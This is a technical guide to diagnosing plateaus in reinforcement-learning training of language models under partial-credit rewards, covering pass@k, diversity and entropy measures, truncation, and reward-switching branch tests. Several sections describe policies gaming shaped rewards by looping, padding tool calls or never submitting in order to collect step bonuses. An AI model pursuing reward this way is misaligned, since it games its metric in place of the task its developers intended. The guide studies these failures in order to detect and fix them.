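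Comparing the runs at the same training step can mislead if one learns faster than the other, because a binary run that has hardly learned anything will also have narrowed very little. It helps to compare them at equal pass@1 as well, and to plot all of training, since a curve like GURU-7B's can look like a loss or a recovery depending on the checkpoint.

The sampling settings must be identical too. *Temperature* controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and *top-p* excludes the least likely ones. Cheng and colleagues found that raising either setting improved GURU's pass@k at large k, so a change in settings between checkpoints could look like a change in the policy. For agents, the maximum number of interaction rounds must also stay the same. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines pass@(k, T) as the probability of success within k attempts of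 at most T rounds each. This probability never falls as k or T increases.

### When no rollout is a full solution

If no rollout succeeds, pass@k is zero for every k at every checkpoint, so it can't show whether the policy is moving towards a solution. The alternatives measure either how good the best failures are or how much the failures differ from one another.

#### The best of k partial scores

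The simplest change is to lower the threshold for success. If a problem has ten tests and most rollouts pass six, the practitioner can count every rollout that passes at least seven as a success and use the same estimator. The threshold has to be above the common partial score, because otherwise pass@k will be close to 100%, which is as uninformative as a pass@k of zero.

*Max@k* avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the expected highest reward among k rollouts, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an unbiased estimator for it. With the n rewards sorted from lowest to highest, g₁ ≤ … ≤ gₙ,

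max@k = Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) · gᵢ / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n

Here C(i − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts so that rollout i ranks highest. For four rollouts with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, max@2 is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.6) / 6, or 0.55, while the mean is 0.4.

Max@k can fall while the mean reward rises. Suppose 10% of rollouts score 0.8 and the rest 0.3, and that after training every rollout scores 0.6. The mean rises from 0.35 to 0.60, but max@16 falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Training has replaced the policy's best partial solutions with a safer one, which is how a plateau would develop. If max@k keeps rising, training is still producing better answers.

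Both measures rely on the partial score, and as mentioned earlier, a program with a wrong approach often outscores every repairable one. When Li and colleagues repeated that analysis with different prompts and a second judge model, this still happened in 29% to 37% of the problems that had both kinds of program. If the 0.8 solutions were brute-force programs, a policy that stops producing them may therefore have lost nothing of value.

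#### The number of different answers

In mathematics, it is easy to count how many different final answers the policy gives to a problem. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted these answers during training with a binary reward, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. Even on problems it had not yet solved, the policy in training gave fewer different answers than the starting model did in the same number of samples.

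This is surprising because a binary reward provides no direct learning signal on a problem where every rollout fails. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones through the shared parameters. The set of wrong answers can therefore shrink without partial credit, so a binary run again serves as the baseline. If the partial-credit run loses much more variety on the same unsolved problems, its reward is probably responsible for the difference.

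Programs are harder to compare because two programs can look different and use the same algorithm. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) argues for measuring variety in solution strategies, since differences between individual tokens are an imperfect guide to it. A language model can sort programs by algorithm, but the number of algorithms counted then depends on that model's judgment. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks whose checker identifies which of the possible solutions an answer represents. One such task is to colour a graph that has several valid colourings.

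A simple count of distinct correct solutions can mislead because it also rises with the success rate. Suppose a problem has four solutions. Before training, the policy succeeds 20% of the time and uses all four equally often. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time, but 90% of its successes use the same solution and the rest are split equally among the other three. The average number of distinct correct solutions in eight rollouts rises from 1.35 to 1.65, even though the policy has become much less varied.

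D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't have this problem, the probability that two correct answers differ. It equals 1 − Σ q², where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. In the example, it falls from 0.75 to 0.19. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with binary rewards, it fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The measure is undefined when there are no correct answers, but the same formula works for failed rollouts if each one gets a label. In mathematics, the label can be the final answer. For programs, it can be the set of tests the program passes, which is already in the log if it records each test separately. If 12 of 16 programs pass the same set and the other four each pass a different set from every other program, 54 of the 120 pairs differ, or 45%. These labels are easy to compute but crude, because different algorithms can pass the same tests, and a new bug in the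 same algorithm can look like a new approach.

Low variety alone doesn't indicate a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, found a valid colouring in all 1,024 of its attempts at 128 graph problems, yet 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. The diagnosis depends on whether variety fell while the policy was still failing, and whether it fell further than in a binary run.

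#### The spread of scores within groups

Training logs usually contain enough to calculate the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A value near zero at a partial score is a sign that the learning signal is disappearing, but the spread of scores is a poor measure of the variety of solutions. Sixteen rollouts that all score 0.6 may be copies of one program or sixteen different ones. If half the rollouts crash and score 0, and the other half are copies of a program that scores 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.3 even though the policy has only one partial solution.

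A wide spread can also push the policy in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues examined 392 problems where no rollout in the group was a full solution. In 225 of them (57%), at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable program had a negative one. The share ranged from 21.5% to 41.9% under other prompts and with the second judge model, so its size is uncertain, but such reversals were common in every version.

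#### Token entropy

Many training programs log *token entropy*, which measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities p, the entropy at that position is −Σ p ln p, and the logged figure is the average over positions. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens have half each. A policy that always writes the same algorithm but varies between two variable names has positive entropy at those positions, so token entropy can reflect differences in wording that don't affect the solution.

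*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes a related objection to token entropy. An answer's correctness depends on the whole rollout, and a policy can keep token entropy high by choosing among plausible tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning. The entropy of whole answers isn't a much better measure, because wrong answers far outnumber right ones and so account for most of the variety.

The opposite error is to read a fall in token entropy as a loss of exploration. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes runs in which token entropy collapsed because most routine tokens became nearly certain, but the policy was still exploring different strategies. *Semantic entropy*, which measures variety in meaning instead of wording, stayed high. Pass@8 on the training problems had levelled off near its maximum and was similar for the two training methods,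 while semantic entropy differed between them.

Average token entropy across all rollouts can fall just because more of them succeed. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares six training objectives at two model sizes and finds higher token entropy in failed rollouts than in successful ones. Calculating the average separately for full solutions and failures removes this effect.

Entropy often falls with pass@k, so it can still be a useful early warning. In GURU-7B, entropy dropped quickly until step 160, then levelled off just as pass@k began to recover. But lower entropy accounts for only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the starting model's.

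## Reading trajectory length and truncation

Most training logs record rollout length, in tokens for single answers or in turns for agents. A rise or fall in mean length is weak evidence of a plateau because its direction depends on the reward. *ASTRA* (2026) compares three runs of a tool-using agent that differed only in the reward. When the reward was the share of required sub-tasks completed, the number of turns grew rapidly until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks completed per tool call, the number of turns dropped sharply. When the reward was the F1 score, which combines the two, both the number of turns and training remained stable.

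Suppose a job has four sub-tasks, and the agent can complete the easiest with one call or all four with eight. Under the per-call reward, stopping after the first sub-task earns 1 and finishing the job earns 0.5. Under the F1 score, stopping earns 0.40 and finishing earns 0.67.

Similar rewards can also push length in opposite directions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on math with a learned score for each reasoning step. In some cases the models wrote out their thinking but never solved the problem, and in others they cut their answers to a single step or none.

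Length becomes useful when the log also contains the score and the reason for stopping. Three patterns are worth looking for:

| Pattern | Length | How rollouts end | Plot to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Falls | The policy stops at a partial score | Length over training, with a separate curve for each score band and stopping reason |
| Collecting points | Rises | The policy continues without progress, often up to the limit | Turns after the last gain in score |
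| Running out of budget | Close to the limit | A limit cuts the rollout off | Share of rollouts truncated |

### Rollouts that stop early

A policy that has learned to stop at a safe score produces shorter rollouts. In the plot, rollouts that the policy ended on its own at a partial score become shorter and more common. If the full solutions are getting shorter instead, the policy is probably just becoming more efficient.

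Training can make a model much more efficient. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of training environments, compares a model before and after training, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Mean length fell from about 12,100 to 7,700 tokens and the truncation rate fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, while accuracy rose.

Length can fall for harmless reasons while the score is flat. Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on math problems for 93 steps. The scores stopped improving before step 30, but the responses kept getting shorter because the model wrote less irrelevant text after its final answer. Counting tokens separately before and after the final answer distinguishes this from a policy that does less work on the problem.

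A policy can also learn to stop early when the reward gives no partial credit. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents only on their successful rollouts. When training rollouts were limited to five steps, every success was short, and the agent often stopped too soon in tests that allowed many more steps. In a larger experiment, a fixed limit of 10 steps made rollouts steadily shorter and led to 59.1% success on a web benchmark. A fixed limit of 30 led to aimless exploration and 45.2% success. When the limit rose from 10 to 30 during training, rollout length fell and then rose, and success reached 64.8%.

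### Rollouts that collect points

If the reward gives credit for individual steps, a policy may get more reward by continuing than by finishing, as the grid-world agent that walked in circles did. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes this in Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to answer chemistry questions with tools. The reward gave credit for each call that appeared in a reference solution and did not penalize extra calls. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions. It used 98% of the required tools, but about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of its rollouts exhausted the budget without an answer. The reward caused these long rollouts, since the model stayed within 0.1 calls of the reference average and always finished when the reward also took extra calls into account.

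A student project at Stanford in 2026 found the same pattern in code repair, on a very small scale. The students left the language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, unchanged and trained a separate controller with about 7,000 parameters to choose the next action, such as editing the program, running the tests or terminating. An episode ended when the controller terminated it or after 20 steps. The students used three rewards. The first gave credit only for terminating with a program that passed the visible tests. The second also penalized computation. The third added eight terms to the first, including bonuses for running tests after an edit and for writing new tests.

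| | Success only | Success minus computing cost | Success plus eight terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode length | 6.4 steps | 5.2 steps | 14.5 steps |
| Share of actions that were "terminate" | 15% | 19% | 4% |
| Held-out problems solved | 74% | 78% | 0% |

All five runs with the extra terms ended at zero, although four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a smaller test sample early in training. Difficulty can't explain this, because the frozen model solved 79% of the held-out problems in a single call. The controller mainly had to stop in time. It earned the success reward only if it terminated, so some of the failed episodes may have contained a working program that it never submitted. With only 29 held-out problems and a tiny controller, the experiment illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how often it occurs when the language model itself is trained.

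The practitioner needs the score after each turn to plot the number of turns after the last gain. For a coding agent, this means saving the files after each edit and running the tests on them later. The count runs from the last turn that raised the best score so far to the end of the rollout. The score has to be the share of tests passed, because a training reward with step bonuses can keep rising even when the agent passes no more tests. A careful agent normally spends some turns checking its work after the last gain, so rollouts from the same run that passed every test provide a baseline.

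Plotting each reward component separately also helps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers and write critiques of them. The paper reports that late in training the critiques became excessively long and repetitive. The critique reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

### Rollouts that run out of budget

A truncated rollout may have been repeating steps without progress, or it may already contain a solution. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent to fix software bugs with a binary reward. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of tokens or turns, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting its fix. These rollouts scored zero, and the mean reward fell until training collapsed. 24.3% of the truncated rollouts contained a working fix. If these proportions held throughout,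 about 5% of all rollouts contained a working fix but scored zero.

The full-solve flag should therefore come from testing the agent's final files, whether or not it submitted them. *SWE-Master* began doing this in training too, with a reward of 0.5 for a working fix in a truncated rollout and 1 for one the agent submitted. Training then became stable, and rollouts grew longer as the reward rose.

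Truncation can also come from problems that the model can't solve. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, another student report from the same Stanford course, Gupta trained Qwen-2.5 0.5B to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, and 0 for a rollout without an answer.

| Outcome | Share at the start | Share after 100 steps | Mean length |
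|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23% | 54% | 338 tokens |
| Wrong answer | 74% | 20% | 546 tokens |
| No answer | 2% | 26% | 1,015 tokens |

Of the rollouts without an answer, 97.7% ended within five tokens of the 1,024-token limit, typically in the middle of trial and error. Lengths within each group hardly changed during training, so these figures imply that the overall mean rose only from about 500 to 560 tokens. Someone tracking only that mean would have missed the thirteenfold rise in unanswered problems.

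Wrong answers that earned 0.1 became much rarer, so this policy had not settled on partial credit. Answers were missing more often on the harder problems, in 42% of rollouts with four numbers and 16% with three. When Gupta penalized missing answers by 0.1, their share fell from 26% to 14%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 54% to 48%. The model mostly replaced missing answers with wrong ones. This was only one run, and the six-point drop in correct answers is close to the variation of about five points between repeat runs.

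### Other causes of a change in length

The training objective can change rollout length even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favors short successes and long failures. If two failed rollouts have the same negative advantage, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token in the longer rollout gets a tenth of the penalty. A policy that mostly fails may therefore write increasingly long answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, where successes and failures roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm.

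Many developers also subtract a penalty for long rollouts. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, add the following term to a binary reward when a rollout of L turns reaches a threshold T₀:

penalty = (T₀ − L) / (T_max − T₀)

T_max is the maximum number of turns. With a threshold of 40 and a maximum of 80, a rollout of 60 turns loses 0.5. A full solution of that length therefore scores 0.5, which is still better than an ordinary failure under the binary reward. With partial credit, however, it would score less than a rollout that stops after 30 turns with 0.6. The penalty would then cause the early stopping, and removing the penalty might be enough to fix the problem.

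A length limit favors shorter answers if truncated ones receive no reward, even without an explicit penalty. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded the limit of 3,072 tokens at the start, and that share fell as the policy adapted. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every truncated rollout −0.5, regardless of its progress. Since a finished rollout can score −1 or lower, a truncated one can score higher than one that finishes badly.

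Some developers exclude truncated rollouts from the update, which removes the training signal that discourages them. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that the more truncated rollouts it excluded, the faster length grew towards the limit. Golubev and colleagues warn that discarding long rollouts also discards examples of looping that the policy should learn to avoid. Results for training as a whole are mixed. Excluding truncated rollouts made training collapse in *SWE-Master*, while *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped with short limits but not with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Anyone comparing length curves from two runs should first check that both handle truncation the same way.

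Unstable training and faulty logs can look like early stopping too. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, saw length and test scores fall together in a preliminary run. Both problems disappeared when they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts was used for only one update. In another run, answers only appeared shorter early in training, because the log averaged their lengths after discarding the longest half of each group.

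### Rerunning checkpoints with a larger budget

Rerunning saved checkpoints with a larger limit, such as twice as many tokens or turns, can show whether the current limit is holding the policy back, and it requires no training. The problems and sampling settings should stay the same, and for agents the time limit may have to rise as well. If the log contains the full state of each rollout, resuming only the truncated ones takes less compute.

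| Result with the larger budget | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Many truncated rollouts become full solutions | The old limit was reducing the full-solve rate |
| They finish, but with partial or wrong solutions | More room isn't enough, and both a plateau and genuine difficulty remain possible |
| They run into the new limit too | The policy may be looping or collecting points, or may need far more room |
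| Few rollouts were truncated, so little changes | The policy stops by itself, and the test can't show what longer attempts would achieve |

*SWE-Master* reports the first result. Its trained agent solved more problems as the limit rose from 25 to 150 turns, reaching 61.4%, though the gains levelled off after about 125. Nohara and colleagues got the third result when they raised a limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most responses that exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one.

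Gupta doubled the budget to 2,048 tokens, but 22% of rollouts still gave no answer. Their mean length was 1,890 tokens, so most of them must have used many of the extra tokens. The model still didn't solve any of the 11 test problems it had never solved before. All 11 require multiplication or division, which the model rarely used, so difficulty is a more likely explanation than the token limit.

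The success rate also fell, from 56.3% to 47.7%, which is harder to explain. Gupta suggests that the extra reasoning led to wrong answers, but the rollouts that needed the higher limit would have scored zero under the old one anyway. With 64 rollouts on each of 50 problems, sampling noise is unlikely to have caused such a large fall. The two evaluations may have differed in another way, or the scoring program may have replaced early correct answers with later wrong ones. A substantial fall in this test is therefore a reason to check the set-up. An agent that is told how many turns remain, as in *SWE-Master*, is an exception, because the new limit can change its behavior from the first turn.

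When a policy stops by itself, the practitioner can add a prompt telling it to check its work and continue. *Thinking vs. Doing* tried this on a web agent before training. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time, and success rose on most of the websites tested, but repeated checks sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. If one such prompt raises a checkpoint's full-solve rate, the policy was stopping too early on at least some problems.

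A negative result is less informative, since a policy trained under a short limit may not have learned to use a longer one. Golubev and colleagues continued training with twice the turns and about twice the context length. Success rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but on two sets of newer problems it fell from 36.5% to 35.0% and rose from 31.2% to 31.7%. They also changed the problem mix and several training settings, so the gain on SWE-bench Verified may not be due to the larger budget.

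## Testing the diagnosis by changing the reward

All the signals so far come from a single run, so they can't show what a different reward would have done. The most direct test is to continue training from the same checkpoint in two branches, one with the partial-credit reward and one with a new reward. If the full-solve rate rises only in the branch with the new reward, the old reward was probably holding the policy back.

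The unchanged branch is necessary because the original run might have made a late jump anyway. Without that branch, a practitioner who switches rewards at step 300 and sees full solutions at step 500 can't tell whether the switch caused them. For the same reason, the unchanged branch has to run as long as the branch with the new reward.

### Keeping everything else the same

Both branches should start from the same parameters and the same optimizer state, which holds running averages of past gradients. They should also use the same problems, group size, limits and scoring program. Their mean rewards aren't comparable, so the practitioner should compare full-solve rates on the same held-out problems.

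Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, set a good standard for such comparisons. They trained six small models in 1,668 runs. Before each study, they wrote down which comparisons would count and how small a difference they would treat as no difference. Compared runs shared random seeds and had equal budgets. One reward scored intermediate steps by sampling continuations from them. It led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points after the same number of generated tokens, because the continuations used 91% of its tokens.

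Binary and pass-rate rewards use the same test results, so switching between them requires no extra tokens. The branches' token use can still diverge if one policy starts to write longer answers.

A new reward can also help simply because it changes the size of the updates. Singh and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing better training problems, but ordinary GRPO came within half a point of that result when they doubled its initial learning rate. Running a third branch with the old reward and a higher learning rate can test for this effect. This test matters most when the branches end only a few points apart.

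Many partial-credit runs don't need the test. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a run in which almost nothing passed the verifier at first, so nearly all the early reward came from partial credit. The held-out success rate still climbed from 3.1% to 68.8% without a change to the reward. Reward and success rose together throughout, and the run was still improving when its budget ran out.

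### Which checkpoint to branch from

Switching to a binary reward too late can make the test much slower. In the 102-answer example, full solutions become steadily rarer under partial credit. With a binary reward from the start, the full-solve rate reaches 50% after about 100 units of time. By the same equations, switching at time 30 takes about 300 more units, and switching at time 100 takes more than 1,000.

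Switching to a binary reward too early can also fail. If the starting model never solves the problem, it may first need partial credit to get closer to a solution. It is therefore usually best to branch from the checkpoint with the highest measured full-solve rate. If every checkpoint has a rate of zero, branching where the partial score levels off is reasonable. *DHRCL* (2026), which trains code models on a sequence of rewards, found that changing stages according to the trend of the training curve worked better than changing at preset steps.

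If changing the reward at an early checkpoint works, the original reward was a poor choice for the rest of the run. Finding out whether the current policy is worth training further requires changing the reward at the latest checkpoint.

### Which reward to switch to

A binary reward is the natural choice if the policy still occasionally writes a full solution, because the common partial solution then gets no reward. If there are no full solutions to reward, a reweighted reward is more promising.

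Suppose nearly every rollout passes the same six of ten tests. A reward that counts only the other four gives 0.25 to a rollout that passes a seventh test and 0 to the common partial solution. The group provides a learning signal if some rollout passes one of those four tests. The policy could later settle at seven tests, so the branch trained on this reward needs the same monitoring as the original run.

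The test also works in the other direction, from a binary reward to partial credit. In the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues, partial credit succeeded where the binary reward stalled. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), partial credit made no detectable difference on tasks where the binary reward had failed to help. One version gave 0.3 for a correct intermediate step, and another gave failed programs up to 0.3, depending on how many held-out examples they got right. The average partial reward of failed rollouts fell from 0.113 to 0.055, so the policy wasn't settling on partial solutions. The same result under all three rewards is evidence that the tasks were genuinely difficult, although this comparison used a single seed.

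### A switch that took 450 steps to work

Sun and colleagues report the clearest example of a successful switch. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of families of synthetic programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so language models couldn't have seen the solutions before.

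They concentrated on a family called HAS, in which the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence of colors. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, its pass@128 on the test problems was zero. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, and the objective had no penalty for drifting from the original model. The results depended on the reward:

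| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | Training stagnated |
| Pass rate throughout | The partial score levelled off after about 100 steps, with a full-solve rate below 0.01% |
| Pass rate, then binary | The full-solve rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose to nearly 100% |

On this evidence, the pass-rate run was in a partial-credit plateau. The same model could learn the same problems, but only with partial credit first and a binary reward afterwards.

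The likely explanation is that pass-rate training made full solutions just common enough for training with the binary reward to reinforce them. With 768 rollouts per step, a full-solve rate of 0.01% produces about one full solution every 13 steps. Under the pass-rate reward, that solution's effect on the policy competes with updates from hundreds of partial solutions. After the switch to the binary reward, groups without a full solution no longer change the policy, so the rare full solutions determine how it changes.

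DELTA also reports late jumps in other runs. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, jumped on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct jumped on REGEX, a family of pattern-matching puzzles, and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. The bouncing-ball run used a binary reward from the start, and its full-solve rate on training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The REGEX run collapsed when training continued after the jump, so saving checkpoints throughout this test is safer than relying on the last one.

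Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make the jump on HAS come earlier. Adding up to three recent successful rollouts to a problem's group worked, but the policy then took longer to converge. Also showing the model its failed tests and letting it continue worked too, but made training less stable. Either change would need its own branch in a diagnostic test, because it alters more than the reward.

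Changing the training problems could replace the partial-credit stage. The model trained first on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. It mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate family was REGEX, but its full-solve rate stayed low when the family was COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number and tests its size. The two families are about equally difficult, but only REGEX involves looking for patterns, as HAS does. A practitioner who had tried only COMPR could easily have concluded that HAS was beyond the model.

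### The same early curves on a harder family

On PREPEND, another Manufactoria family, the pass rate again rose modestly and levelled off early, while the full-solve rate stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues present this as a limit of partial credit, and they think this limit depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the problems.

After the first 100 steps, the HAS and PREPEND runs look much the same. In both, the partial score has stopped rising and the full-solve rate is indistinguishable from zero on a plot. These curves alone give no good reason to expect one family to be learnable and the other not.

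An exact count of full solutions might separate them. A run with these settings samples 76,800 rollouts in 100 steps, so a full-solve rate of 0.01% would produce about eight full solutions. Most plots would not show these eight, but they would give a binary reward something to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues don't report switching to a binary reward on PREPEND, the step that worked on HAS, so this case doesn't establish that the task is genuinely difficult. If the policy never wrote a full solution, though, a binary reward would have given it nothing to learn from, and failure would have been weak evidence of difficulty. A reweighted reward or an intermediate family with similar puzzles would be a better test.

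### A switch that gained nothing

Li and colleagues tried the same sequence of rewards on ordinary programming problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the pass rate for the first 256 of 768 steps and on a binary reward for the rest:

| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary throughout | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Pass rate throughout | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Pass rate, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |

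The two-stage run did no better than a binary reward alone, with a difference of about one of the 403 test problems at pass@16. The relevant comparison for diagnosing a plateau is with the run that kept the pass-rate reward. The two-stage run solved about nine more problems than that run at pass@16 but did slightly worse at pass@1. The switch may have removed a small plateau, but the nine-problem gap is hardly larger than the seven-problem gap between the binary and pass-rate runs, which chance could explain.

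The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for their results:

| | Sun and colleagues, HAS | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 742 puzzles from one family | 3,521 varied programming problems |
| Binary reward alone | Training stagnated | Worked as well as any reward tried |
| Steps after the switch | About 450 before the jump | 512 in total |
| Average visits to each problem in those steps | 29 | 9 |
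| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |

The most important difference is probably that Li's model already solved many of the problems. A binary reward could train it from the first step, so there was no initial barrier for partial credit to remove. The HAS puzzles also share one strategy, so a policy that discovers it on a few puzzles can use it on the rest. Competition problems need many different algorithms, so learning to solve one problem is less likely to help with the others.

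Partial credit can also help when the starting success rate is low but above zero. Sun and colleagues compared two training runs on REGEX, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct had some initial success. One used a binary reward from the start, and the other used a pass-rate reward for 100 steps before switching to a binary reward. The second run improved faster and more steadily.

### How long to wait

Suppose a practitioner gives up on the new reward if the full-solve rate is still below 1% after a fixed number of steps. Sun and colleagues used 16 H100 GPUs for about three days per 1,000 steps, so each rule has a known cost:

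| Steps allowed after the switch | Verdict on the HAS run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The switch failed (wrong) | 115 |
| 300 | The switch failed (wrong) | 346 |
| 500 | The switch worked (right) | 576 |

The 500-step rule works with only about 50 steps to spare. If the practitioner had already trained on the pass rate for 100 steps and counted from the start of training, even this rule would have stopped the run too soon.

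A limit of 500 steps wouldn't be safe for other runs either. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny transformer on modular arithmetic with ten random seeds and otherwise identical settings. The late jumps came anywhere from about epoch 320 to 760. This was supervised training, so the numbers don't transfer to reinforcement learning, but the same kind of variation could easily turn a wait of 450 steps into one of 600.

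#### Counting successes instead of steps

A limit based on the number of successes makes more sense, because a binary reward can teach the policy to solve a problem only when some rollout solves it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. The models had to learn to switch tools after repeated failures, which some almost never did at first.

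Before training, the team calculated how many groups over the whole run should contain at least one rollout that switches tools and wins. This number predicted which runs would learn to switch. One run in ten learned to switch when about 10 such groups were expected, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Counting individual successes predicted this less well, since a second success in the same group adds little.

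If the policy solves every problem at the same rate s, and each step has B groups of G rollouts, the expected number of groups with a success per step is

B × (1 − (1 − s)^G)

With the 48 groups of 16 that Sun and colleagues used, this gives the following waiting times:

| Full-solve rate at the switch | Groups with a success per step | Steps to reach 35 | Steps to reach 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1 | 5 | 11 |
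| 0.1% | 0.76 | 46 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 0.077 | 456 | 1,042 |
| 0.001% | 0.0077 | about 4,600 | about 10,400 |

The 456 steps in the third row are close to the wait on HAS, but this only weakly supports the threshold. Sun and colleagues report only that the rate was below 0.01% under the pass-rate reward, and the thresholds come from models with at most 85 million parameters. The threshold also changed with the training recipe, and a lower learning rate required two to three times as many successful groups. The table is more useful for showing how sensitive the wait is to the starting rate. Two checkpoints with rates of 0.01% and 0.001% look identical on a plot, but the second may need ten times as many steps.

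A practitioner could therefore stop the new branch if it has produced a few hundred groups with a success and its full-solve rate still hasn't risen. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used their count for prediction and didn't test it as a stopping rule, so the exact number is a judgment call. If the branch produces no successes, the rule never triggers, which is appropriate for a binary reward.

#### Using the budget well

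One long branch is usually better than several short ones. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, the number of seeds with at least one success fell from 9 out of 10 to 7, 5 and 3. Continuing a failed run worked in 21 of 30 cases. No run learned one rare behavior on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times as much.

Repeating problems also helped. With groups of 256, only 1 of 10 runs succeeded when the model trained on 400 problems once each, but all 10 did when it trained on the same problems eight times each. The 29 visits to each HAS puzzle may have contributed to the jump on HAS.

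Waiting can do harm if the full-solve rate is falling. In the puzzle experiments, using the usual tool still won most games, so the binary reward kept reinforcing it. When switching tools was too rare to learn, training cut the remaining probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. A binary reward can similarly strengthen the policy's habits on easy problems and make rare solutions to hard ones even rarer.

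During the flat stretch, the most useful thing to plot is the number of problems the policy has solved for the first time. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes tracking these events because a group reward of zero doesn't show which unsolved problems are close to being solved. It also found that failed rollouts on problems the model later solved had a distinctive pattern of token entropy early in the answer, which might eventually help predict a jump.

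If no new problems join the list, training longer is unlikely to help. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) started with 2,000 competition math problems and identified 147 that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. Most of these provided no learning signal throughout training.

### How many seeds to run

Repeat runs matter most when success depends on a few rare rollouts. In one set of 210 runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine test rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Near the threshold, some runs learned to switch tools while others with identical settings did not. Results were similarly split in the IFBench experiment, where a real language model trained with the binary reward learned both constraints in only about half of the runs.

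If each run has a 50% chance of success, three runs all fail one time in eight. The highest success probability still reasonably compatible with uniform failure falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on the chance that a run succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

A practitioner can learn much more from one success than from one failure. A rise from under 1% to nearly 100% can't be sampling noise, so a single successful branch proves that training can reach full solutions. It takes more runs to show that the new reward caused the rise. If three branches with the new reward all succeed and three unchanged branches all fail, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. Sun and colleagues list only one seed in their training settings, so their HAS result proves that the sequence can work but doesn't show how often it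 does.

Using the same seed in both branches reduces some of the noise, but the branches can still differ for reasons other than the reward. In Ootani's experiments, changing only the number of processor threads reversed the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs with the same seed, although the overall success rate hardly changed. The two branches should therefore run on the same hardware and software, and even then the practitioner needs several pairs of branches.

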